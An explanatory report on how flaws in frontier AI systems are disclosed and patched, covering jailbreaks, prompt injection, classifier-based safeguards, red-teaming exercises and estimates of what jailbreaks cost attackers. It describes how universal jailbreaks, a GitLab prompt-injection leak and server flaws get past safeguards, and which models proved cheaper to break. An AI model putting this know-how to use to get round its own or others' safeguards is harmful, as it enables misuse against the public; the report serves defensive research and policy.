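# Disclosing and patching flaws in frontier AI systems, and what this does to attackers' costs

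## What is a flaw in an AI system, and how does software security deal with flaws?

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable AI models of its day, together with the software people use to access it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Their developers forbid some uses, such as help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, and build defences against them. A flaw is any property of the system that lets someone misuse it, steal it or make it break its developer's rules. Outsiders find many of these flaws, and may then tell the developer, tell everyone or keep the method secret. Their choice affects the attacker's cost, meaning the money, time and skill needed to get one harmful result that the attacker can use.

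Software companies have faced a similar problem for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines vulnerabilities in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* as "conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting form, defines an AI flaw in almost the same words but widens the policy to cover safety and other undesirable effects. Every security vulnerability in an AI system is therefore a flaw, but a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent also has a flaw, even if its code runs as the programmers intended. *FLARE-AI* also distinguishes flaws from incidents, which are events that have already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy.

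### The layers of a deployed model

A model in public use is made up of layers. The bottom layer is the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so developers who sell access usually keep the weights secret.

The next layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline requests it considers dangerous, such as questions about how to build a bomb. Because this training changes the weights, a thief who copied them would get the refusals too, but could remove them with further training.

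The developer places classifiers around the model. These are separate, usually smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block dangerous ones. Some read the model's activations, the internal signals it produces while it works. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that a harmful request then has to get past several machine-learning systems instead of one.

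Account controls limit who may use the system and how much. A developer can ask for proof of identity before giving access to sensitive functions, watch for suspicious patterns of use, and close accounts. The safeguards consist of refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and account controls.

All of this runs on servers, which are ordinary computers in data centres that store the weights and answer requests. Most requests from other companies' software arrive through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to the model and receive an answer.

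### Where the flaws are

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The attacker is the user, who wraps a forbidden request in other text so that the model answers what it would otherwise refuse. Many jailbreaks work for only one or a few requests. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons, without being redesigned for each one. CNAS extends the term to techniques that work across domains. Its example is "Do Anything Now", a text from the early days of ChatGPT that users could add to almost any question, whether about cyberattacks, weapons or prohibited sexual content.

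The term "universal" is not used consistently. Longpre and colleagues call a flaw universal when it affects many developers' systems at once, which is a different property. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, use the clearer word "transferable" for this. A universal jailbreak may work on only one company's model, while a narrow one may work on every company's.

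Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in who attacks whom. Many products feed a model outside text, such as web pages, emails or documents, along with the product developer's instructions. An attacker hides instructions in that text and the model follows them, often harming the user or the company that built the product. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of the kinds of mistake that produce vulnerabilities, has an entry for this weakness. According to the entry in GCVE's *CWE-1427*, the product builds its prompts in a way that causes the model to fail to distinguish user-supplied input from the developer's directives. According to the notes to the same entry in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, any outside source that may hold untrusted data is potentially malicious, and jailbreaking may have a different root cause and so need a different entry.

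The programming interface can leak information about the model that its developer meant to keep private, in the worst case part of the weights. The leak may come from the model's answers or from the technical data that some interfaces return with them. This can happen even if every safeguard against harmful answers works, because each request can look harmless on its own.

The last kind of flaw is an ordinary bug in the servers. The machines that hold the weights run operating systems, databases and login pages like any other company's, and these have the same kinds of bugs. A familiar vulnerability, such as one that lets an intruder read files, may therefore expose the model's weights.

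### How coordinated disclosure arose

In the 1980s and 1990s, many software companies wanted vulnerabilities kept secret, arguing that attackers could not use what they did not know about. Supporters of full disclosure replied that attackers found the vulnerabilities anyway, and that companies felt no pressure to fix flaws that no outsider had heard of. These supporters published the details, sometimes with working attack code, on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which began in 1993.

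Coordinated disclosure is the compromise. The finder tells the developer privately, allows time for a fix (the embargo), and then publishes. The details stay private while users are defenceless, but the company knows that they will come out. CERT/CC argues for waiting because a warning without a remedy can give attackers the advantage until a remedy exists. It also holds that there is no optimal formula for disclosure short of not creating vulnerabilities in the first place.

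The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) dates from 1988, the year the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disabled a large part of the early internet. Its *CVD Guide* traces its work on coordinating disclosure back to that year. A coordinator is a neutral body that passes a report to every affected developer and oversees the embargo. It is most useful when a finder cannot reach the company, when the two are in dispute, or when dozens of companies use the same faulty component. As CERT/CC describes a case, everyone involved, including the finder and the company, keeps asking what they should do with what they know, and who else needs to know what, and when. The case ends when no one has anything left to do and no one else needs to be told. According to the survey of reporting channels by Longpre and colleagues, CERT/CC takes vulnerability reports about any maker's system, including AI systems.

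Coordination also required common names for vulnerabilities. By the late 1990s several databases each used their own, so it was hard to tell whether entries in two databases described the same vulnerability. Mann and Christey (1999), of the MITRE Corporation, proposed a shared list, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). According to the CVE Program's *History*, they presented the idea at a workshop at Purdue University in January 1999, and the list opened to the public that September with 321 entries. MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity* reports that more than 400 organisations in 40 countries can now assign CVE numbers, and The Record reported that the programme expected to catalogue more than 45,000 vulnerabilities in one year.

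A CVE number identifies a vulnerability so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one, but it doesn't indicate how urgent the vulnerability is. Speakers at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026) made this point repeatedly, because AI tools now find bugs faster than people can check them. Participants complained of duplicates, false positives and reports that AI tools had padded or made up, and several thought that repair had become the bottleneck. The practice that AI developers are borrowing from is therefore under some strain itself.

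### One vulnerability from report to installation

GitLab is a platform where companies store code and discuss work in tickets called issues, some of which are private. A researcher found that an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. This is a convenient example because GitLab is conventional software with a language model inside it, and the vulnerability went through the usual process for software flaws.

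The researcher, who goes by the name joaxcar, reported the flaw privately through GitLab's bug bounty on HackerOne, according to the record held by CIRCL. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and HackerOne is a company that runs such programmes. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) is the most recent official description of the steps that normally follow a report. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the US National Security Agency and partners in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

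CISA wants a company to publish a disclosure policy before it receives any reports. The policy should state what researchers may test, how to report vulnerabilities, and what they can expect in return. It should also include a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith. Researchers should go no further into the system than is necessary to confirm that a vulnerability exists. A good report contains a summary, an impact assessment, and a minimal proof of concept.

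The company then acknowledges the report. CISA suggests doing so within two to three business days and using a channel separate from customer support, where staff may overlook a report or disclose it by accident. Staff then triage the report by checking that the vulnerability is real and using some measure of its severity to decide how quickly to deal with it.

The usual measure is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams maintains. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions. Can the attacker work over a network? Does he need an account first? How much can he read, change or shut down? A formula turns the answers into a number from 0 to 10, and anything from 9 upwards counts as critical. CISA also uses a decision method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which sorts cases by what to do about them. For the GitLab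 vulnerability its entries were no known exploitation, an attack that could not be automated, and total technical impact. That is a serious hole which nobody was known to be using. (Jailbreaks fit these questions badly, and CNAS has proposed separate ones for them.)

The developers write a patch, and CISA advises them to show it to the researcher, who can confirm that it works. They should also look for other mistakes of the same kind. The embargo is in force during this work. Many researchers limit it to 90 days, but CISA leaves its length open to negotiation and warns that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk. An attacker may find the same flaw independently, and a leak becomes more likely as more people learn of it.

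Meanwhile the vulnerability gets its CVE number, often from the company itself. The company can reserve a number while the details are still private and publish the record later. The GitLab vulnerability is CVE-2024-3303, and its record appeared on 13 February 2025. The year in the number suggests that it was reserved in 2024, at least six weeks before the record was published.

A flaw is made public in an advisory, which CISA says should include a description, the affected products and versions, the root cause, a severity rating, any sign of attacks, the fix, and credit for the researcher. If a coordinator has taken part, everyone aims to publish at the same time, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. The GitLab record has most of this information on one page. It classifies the weakness as CWE-1427 and lists as affected every version from 16.0 up to the repaired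 releases 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. It also links to GitLab's own ticket and the HackerOne report, and marks both as needing permission to read. A customer could learn from the record whether to worry and what to install, but not how the attack worked.

The company does not control installation. Organisations that run GitLab on their own machines were safe only once their administrators had installed a repaired release. This is the practical reason for publishing an advisory. CISA asks companies to stop making silent fixes, in which the vendor repairs a vulnerability without mentioning it in the release notes. It cites CERT/CC's observation that users are far less likely to install such fixes widely.

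### What the process takes for granted

Each of these steps depends on an assumption about the vulnerability that people in software security rarely need to state. The table shows how a jailbreak compares with each assumption.

| Assumption | Typical software vulnerability | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw is discrete | One mistake, which the vendor can fix separately | One technique with many possible wordings |
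| Others can reproduce it | The same steps normally give the same result | Probabilistic: the same prompt may work only some of the time |
| It has one owner | Usually a single vendor | Often works on several developers' models |
| The owner can fix it | A patch normally closes the hole | Developers seldom fix it for good |
| Users must install the fix | Yes, for software on their own machines | No: the developer changes its own servers |

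The right-hand column describes tendencies, and the middle column also has exceptions. Deciding whether flaws are discrete, for example, takes judgment even in ordinary software. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), assigners should ask whether two problems are "independently fixable" and give them separate numbers if they are. If in doubt, they should issue one number. With jailbreaks, it is hard to say what counts as a single flaw. A user who changes a few words may have the same jailbreak or a new one, and the developer may block the first version without blocking the second.

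Flaws can also be difficult to reproduce. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a single test cannot establish that a prompt works reliably or that it is harmless. According to Cattell and Ghosh (2024), machine learning differs from traditional software both because concerns about it, such as bias, go beyond security and because a reported problem has to meet a threshold of statistical validity. Longpre and Appel therefore ask reporters to state how often the bad output appears for the relevant prompts. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need to know the model, its version, the channel the reporter used to access it and the location, but most forms collect only the model's name.

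Software comes closest to AI on the question of who owns a flaw. Many products contain the same third-party components, so a single bug can involve dozens of vendors, and CERT/CC offers extensive advice on such cases. In the CVE Program, products that are vulnerable because they share code get one CVE number, and those that don't share it should get different ones. But a jailbreak can transfer between two models whose developers have never shared any code. Longpre and Appel observe that a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute seem to regard the matter as unsolved. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, one question on which they wanted more research was how different parties could work together on attacks that transfer across models.

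A patch to an AI system is any change to the model or the system around it that stops a known flaw from working, even one as small as retraining a classifier. Software patches can be incomplete, and the CVE rules allow a new number for the insecurity that remains. Models are harder to fix completely because they learn where to refuse from examples, and what they learn is an approximation. CNAS concludes that better data can sharpen the boundary between refusal and compliance but that some of it will always be open to attack, though developers can make attacks much harder.

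The last assumption does not hold for AI systems that run on the developer's servers, which helps the developer. When OpenAI or Anthropic changes a classifier on its servers, every user gets the new version at once, without needing to know about it. If the developer has released a model's weights for download, however, it cannot update the copies.

OpenAI's rules for assigning CVE numbers show how one developer sorts these cases. OpenAI (2025) says it will generally assign numbers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, including those that users must act to resolve. It generally assigns none to problems on its own servers. The policy excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI asks people to report through separate channels. The CVE Program does not require that exclusion, and its rules forbid assigners to decide a case solely because the technology is artificial intelligence. The rules also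 advise against treating the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. They do not mention classifiers, but a classifier seems to be detection of this kind. A leak of private tickets through prompt injection could therefore receive a number, CVE-2024-3303, while a universal jailbreak of an OpenAI model would receive none under the company's policy.

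## How does a developer patch a model, and how much does a patch fix?

When a model runs on the developer's own servers, patching it takes about as long as making and testing the change. Closing an account takes minutes, while retraining a classifier has taken Anthropic up to several weeks. Retraining the model itself usually takes longer, because it can change how the model behaves on every other subject. The quickest patches are useful, but attackers can often get around them with little effort.

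### Accounts and known prompts

The quickest patch starts with the logs of user requests. Staff close accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers, or add the text of a known jailbreak to a filter that rejects any request containing it. Neither step changes the model or its classifiers. To test the filter, staff resend the recorded jailbreak, then run the filter on a sample of ordinary traffic to see what else it blocks.

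Developers can learn a lot from logs, because breaking a well-guarded model tends to take many attempts. In February 2025 Anthropic put a version of Claude behind new classifiers and invited the public to attack it for a week. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions, an average of nearly 900 each. The company left the classifiers unchanged so that everyone attacked the same target. Anthropic wrote that on a live service it could look more closely at users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and update the classifiers if it discovered a vulnerability.

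But a banned user can open another account or spread the attempts over several, and changing a few words may be enough to get past a filter.

### Retraining a classifier from a few examples

A filter matches text, whereas a classifier can learn what a family of jailbreaks has in common. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how few examples it needs. They started from a discouraging record: attackers had publicly broken even state-of-the-art defences within hours of their release. Instead of looking for a defence that would resist everything, they asked whether a developer could watch for new jailbreaks and block each family soon after it appeared. Their most successful method would work like this in practice:

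1. The developer obtains at least one working example of the jailbreak, from an outside report or from its own logs.
2. A language model summarises the approach in the example and writes a similar prompt for a different harmful request. It repeats this until there are about 1,000 variations.
3. The developer labels the variations as harmful and mixes them with ordinary requests that it labels as harmless.
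4. It trains the classifier further on this mixture.
5. The classifier gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which to block. Peng and colleagues chose it so that the classifier would refuse about as many ordinary requests as before.
6. The developer tries the new classifier on fresh jailbreaks of the same family, on altered versions missing from the training data, and on ordinary requests. If the results are good, it puts the classifier on its servers.

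The experiment used six published jailbreak strategies against three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, each behind a small, freely available classifier. The researchers used separate sets of 100 harmful requests for the training examples and for each test, so the classifier could not succeed by memorising topics. Training the classifier on one example of each strategy, along with variations on it, made attacks of the same kind succeed 99.6% less often on average, and altered versions 93.6% less often. When the researchers trained it on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks across both tests still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full 1,000 variations per strategy.

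Peng and colleagues compared retraining the classifier with four cheaper methods. One automated the prompt blocking described above by having a language model write text patterns for a filter to match. With one example per strategy, the patterns cut the success rate of the same attacks more than fifteenfold, but when the attacks changed, they lost much more of their effect than the retrained classifier did. The other three methods trained a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts, showed the existing classifier the most similar known jailbreaks, or added a protective text to each request. All of them helped against altered attacks, but retraining helped most.

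These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers chose the altered versions themselves, whereas a real attacker can study the patched system and look for what it misses, as they acknowledge. They also drew the ordinary requests for training and testing from the same collection of chats, which may partly explain why refusals rose so little. The method also works only if the developer notices the jailbreak. A patch cannot recall an answer that a user has already received, so Peng and colleagues think rapid response should not be the only defence where one answer could cause great harm. It suits cases in which the attacker needs a long series of answers.

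### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Anthropic based its next classifiers on a "constitution", a plain-language list of what users may and may not ask for (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The chemical-weapons version allows questions about high-school chemistry but not about purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes requests and answers for each category, and other programs translate them, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic used this material to train one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. After each word or word fragment, the second classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it cuts the answer off once its score passes a threshold. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new training data.

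Anthropic tested a prototype by red-teaming it, which means inviting people to attack it to find its flaws. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model gave. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, too much for a usable product.

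A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, was practical. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. It cut the success rate of a large set of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Human attackers were harder to stop. In the public exercise of February 2025, nobody got through all eight questions on the guarded Claude in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak, and estimated that participants spent about 3,700 hours in total. They had an advantage that a criminal would lack, because an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough.

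In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published the successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They had found attacks that got past the earlier classifiers because one read only the request and the other only the answer, so they replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads both together. It was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run.

They cut the extra computation by checking in two stages. In the final system, a linear probe, which is a very simple classifier, reads the model's activations. This takes almost no extra computation because the model produces the activations anyway. The probe sends about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block. Because a false alarm from the probe doesn't block a request by itself, the developer can make the probe very sensitive.

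The table gives figures from Cunningham and colleagues. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of live traffic refused | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
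| One classifier reading request and answer | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system, with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost saving is the most certain of these results. The final system needs 3.5% of the computing the previous classifiers needed. If those classifiers added roughly a quarter to the cost of running the model, as they did in 2025, the new ones add less than 1%.

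The improvement in the refusal rate is smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but the previous-generation system in their own comparison had a rate of only 0.073%. The 0.38% came from a sample of 5,000 conversations and represented about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant.

The evidence on robustness is even weaker, because the counts are so small. At the two-stage system's rate, the red-teamers would have found one or two serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one, which hardly shows that the final system is harder to break. They also found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours, which is encouraging. But according to a footnote in the same paper, participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system either, while experts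 working outside the programme did, with much effort and automated tools.

Even a classifier that an attacker can evade may make the answers he gets less accurate. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions from Cunningham and colleagues. When they wrapped the questions in each of two attacks of the kind that had evaded the older classifiers, the scores fell to 32.3% and 49%. The prompting needed to get past the safeguards had made the model worse at science. The researchers worried about the gap between the two scores because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

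### The safety margin

A developer can also make a classifier stricter without retraining it, by lowering the threshold. Anthropic sets its thresholds so that the classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests the safety margin. The counts below are invented and assume a service that receives 100 attacks and 100,000 harmless requests.

| Setting | Attacks blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
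|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin | 80 | 50 |
| Medium margin | 95 | 400 |
| Wide margin | 99 | 3,000 |
| Medium margin, better classifier | 99 | 400 |

Widening the margin from narrow to medium stops 15 more attacks but blocks 350 more harmless requests, or about 23 for each additional attack stopped. Widening it again, from medium to wide, stops only four more attacks and blocks 2,600 more harmless requests, or 650 for each. Because harmless requests are far more common than attacks, almost everyone blocked under the wide margin is innocent. A developer might accept that for questions about nerve agents but not for questions about ordinary software. The last row shows that successful retraining can make the classifier better at telling attacks from harmless requests, so it catches more attacks and harmless users notice no difference.

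A patch can combine the two effects, and outsiders may be unable to tell how much each contributed. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a technique that got Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model, to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and the US government restricted access to the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the patch that followed. The company trained a new classifier on the behaviour in the report, and the system now blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, it tells the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic finished this work less than three weeks after the government's order. However, the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

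Anthropic doesn't say how many more. It also doesn't say how well the classifier stops variations on the technique, so the 99% figure applies only to the technique that was reported. Government researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extremely strong.

Anthropic also maintains that the technique only got past blocks that serve as a safety margin. Its classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, to benign ones, such as debugging. Finding vulnerabilities that other available models can already find counts as low-risk. Anthropic expects to allow many such requests but blocks a large fraction of them as a precaution. If that account is right, the patch denied attackers very little and inconvenienced programmers.

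Retraining can also narrow the margin. Fable 5 went on sale with almost all biology blocked, including many ordinary health questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company spent several weeks building a better classifier. Staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, generated new training data, and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and research that could be used for either purpose. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. The company doesn't give a matching figure for missed attacks, so readers can't tell whether the new classifier misses more of them.

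### Changing the interface, the model or the list of users

A developer patches a leak through the programming interface by changing ordinary code, for example so that the servers no longer return some technical data. OpenAI and Google made such changes in 2024, after researchers recovered part of the weights of some of their models. A programmer may write the change in a day, but customers' software may depend on the old output and need time to adapt. The patch is easier to test than a classifier, because the server either returns the data or it doesn't. It fails if the same information leaks by another route.

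The prototype of Constitutional Classifiers also had a flaw in the server software around its classifier. One report in the red-teaming programme looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to this flaw, which let the system send up to 128 more tokens (words or word fragments) after the classifier had flagged an answer. Retraining the classifier would not have helped, because it had flagged the answer correctly.

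To patch the model itself, the developer gives it further safety training on jailbreaks that worked, each paired with the refusal the developer wants. This alters the weights, so the developer has to test the whole model again, both for the flaw and for any loss of ability elsewhere. In early experiments by Sharma and colleagues, this kind of training did not generalise reliably, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

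They also replayed a sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme against several versions of the system. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them, and refusal training reduced this only to about 14%. A classifier on requests lowered the rate to 2%, and a second classifier on answers lowered it to 0.5%. The comparison is biased against refusal training, because participants had written the prompts to get past a model that already had it, but the difference is still large enough to explain why developers now rely on classifiers for most patches.

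Restricting access leaves the flaw in place but reduces the number of people who can exploit it. A developer that has verified who its users are or where they work can apply different safeguards to different groups. For example, Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. At launch, Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Life scientists can now apply through a verification programme to use versions that are more permissive about biology.

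A developer can suspend access for all users immediately, but it needs time to set up checks on individuals. When the US government barred foreign nationals from the two models in June, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. To test an access rule, a developer has to find out whether impostors can pass the checks, which it cannot do by replaying old jailbreaks. Even if impostors fail, an approved user may lend out an account or lose control of it.

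### Open weights

All these patches depend on the developer's control of the servers. Once the developer releases a model's weights for download, it cannot change the copies on other people's machines. It can publish a corrected version, but an attacker has no reason to install it. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can also leave out the classifiers and account controls, and train away the refusals. A company that hosts an open model for its customers can add classifiers, but these protect only that service.

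The developer of an open model therefore has to prevent misuse before release. It can keep dangerous material out of the training data or try to make the model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Sharma and colleagues note that unlearning often fails to erase the knowledge fully, and that filtering the data is less flexible than using a classifier.

Open models also limit what a patch to a closed model can achieve. When Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, Kimi K2.7 found them all and produced the one attack demonstration that Fable 5 had written. Kimi K2.7 comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that releases the weights of its Kimi models, so anyone with a copy could still do the same after Anthropic's patch.

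### One technique, a class of techniques, or the weakness underneath

A patch may stop only the technique in the report, as the 99% figure for Fable 5 shows, or it may stop a whole class of related techniques, including some that nobody has reported. Peng and colleagues measured this broader effect with altered attacks. Neither kind of patch removes the underlying weakness, because the model still has the dangerous knowledge and its safeguards only approximately separate that knowledge from the rest. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks.

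Redesigning the safeguards can fix more than adding examples. When Cunningham and colleagues let one classifier read the request and the answer together, they removed the reason a group of attacks had worked. The rate of serious jailbreaks fell by about half. The papers on the old and new designs came out almost a year apart.

According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google encourages people to report jailbreaks but excludes them from the bug bounty for its AI products, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reject this reason in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, arguing that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a research training programme, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that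 tests models for their developers.

Google's description fits the underlying weakness, but a developer can respond to a report of one jailbreak before fixing that weakness. Peng and colleagues blocked most altered attacks after seeing one example of each strategy, and Anthropic had a classifier for the Amazon technique within three weeks.

Their reply leaves open how many classes there are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. If most of these jailbreaks are similar, a few rounds of retraining could stop them together. If they aren't, the developer will have to keep patching, and each patch may make the model refuse more harmless requests. Quick retraining may not work on some jailbreaks, since Anthropic allows for cases that exploit a fundamental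 capability of the model and would take a long time to patch.

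## What does it cost to break a model, and do patches raise the cost?

Developers usually describe a patch by the share of attacks it blocks. Attackers care more about how much it costs to get past the patch, because they can usually retry after a failure. A patch deters them only if it makes a useful answer noticeably more expensive to get, and researchers have begun to measure what such answers cost.

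### A formula for the attacker's cost

An attacker pays once to find a jailbreak and then a little more each time he uses it. A simple formula gives the cost of each useful harmful answer:

cost per useful answer = F/N + c/p

F is the cost of finding the jailbreak, including the attacker's own time, and N is the number of useful answers he gets from it before the developer patches it. Each attempt costs c and has probability p of producing a useful answer. If p is the same for every attempt, he needs an average of 1/p attempts per useful answer, so each useful answer costs him c/p plus F/N, his share of F.

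The table's numbers are illustrative, not measured. It assumes that c is $1, p is one half, and each attacker gets ten useful answers a day.

| Situation | F | N | Cost per useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker, patch after a day | $14,000 | 10 | $1,402 |
| One attacker, patch after 100 days | $14,000 | 1,000 | $16 |
| 100 attackers share the jailbreak, patch after a day | $14,000 | 1,000 | $16 |
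| Next jailbreak after a narrow patch, itself patched after a day | $200 | 10 | $22 |
| Next jailbreak after a broad patch, itself patched after a day | $28,000 | 10 | $2,802 |

The first two rows differ only in how fast the developer reacts, and the slow patch makes each answer almost 90 times cheaper. Sharing a jailbreak can undo the benefit of a fast patch. If 100 people use the same one, together they get 1,000 answers in a single day and pay for only one search.

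In the fourth row, the developer has blocked little more than the reported technique, so the attacker finds a working variation for $200. Patching within a day then achieves little, because the attacker can afford a new variation every day. In the last row, the patch covers the whole class of techniques, and the next search costs twice as much as the first.

A fast patch does nothing against an attacker who needs only one answer. His N is 1 however quickly the developer reacts, so he bears the whole of F, and only a higher F can deter him. Patching speed matters more against attackers who need many answers, such as a criminal group that wants help with repeated intrusions.

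Other safeguards fit into the formula. A developer that closes accounts raises c, because the attacker has to keep opening new ones. A jailbreak that makes the model less accurate has a lower p, since p counts only useful answers. But the formula leaves out the risk of arrest, which may deter people who could easily afford the attack.

### FAR.AI's price list

FAR.AI has tried to estimate F in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks against seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, in June and July 2026. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and added a few of their own. They adapted the public techniques instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have patched any widely circulated text. A program combined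 the techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more.

The researchers tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical questions that outside experts had reviewed. The other half had an obviously harmful purpose. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If an attack worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 others, and if it passed again, on all 72. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a domain.

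The table shows the results for the newest model from each company.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average spending per jailbreak found at random | Estimated cost of finding a first one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 outside biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 outside biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
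| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

The two cost columns measure different things. The $58 for Grok 4.5 is what the researchers spent on random attacks divided by the number of jailbreaks they found. Many of those jailbreaks are near-copies of one another, and an attacker needs only one but has to test it on enough requests to know that it is reliable. The last column accounts for both the near-copies and the testing, so it is closer to F.

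The estimated cost still depends heavily on assumptions about the attacker. An attacker who skipped the cheap first test and tried every attack on about 100 requests would pay $719 to $954 for his first jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Timm and colleagues varied their other assumptions, the dollar figures changed but the models stayed in the same order, so the ranking deserves more trust than the dollar figures.

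The $14,200 figure, by contrast, is an estimated minimum, calculated from experiments in which no attack succeeded. After 1,000 failures, for example, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks of the same kind would work, so a searcher should expect to need more than 330 tries. Multiplying the number of tries by the cost of each gives the minimum. Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where they also found no universal jailbreak. The figure therefore reflects how much they tested, and the true cost for a given model could be far higher.

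FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), presents the results more starkly, reporting that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. The technical report contradicts this, since none of the attacks was universal in biology, and most of the successful random attacks worked in only one domain. The announcement also prices cyberattacks on Grok 4.5 at $24. This appears to be another average per jailbreak found, as the technical report puts the cost of finding a first one at $206.

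Timm and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their prices leave out the cost of building FAR.AI's software, which they assume the attacker already has. The automatic graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers identified, so the counts are probably too low. The graders also didn't check whether the answers were correct. The accuracy losses that Cunningham and colleagues measured in Claude Opus 4 would make a jailbreak less useful, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable.

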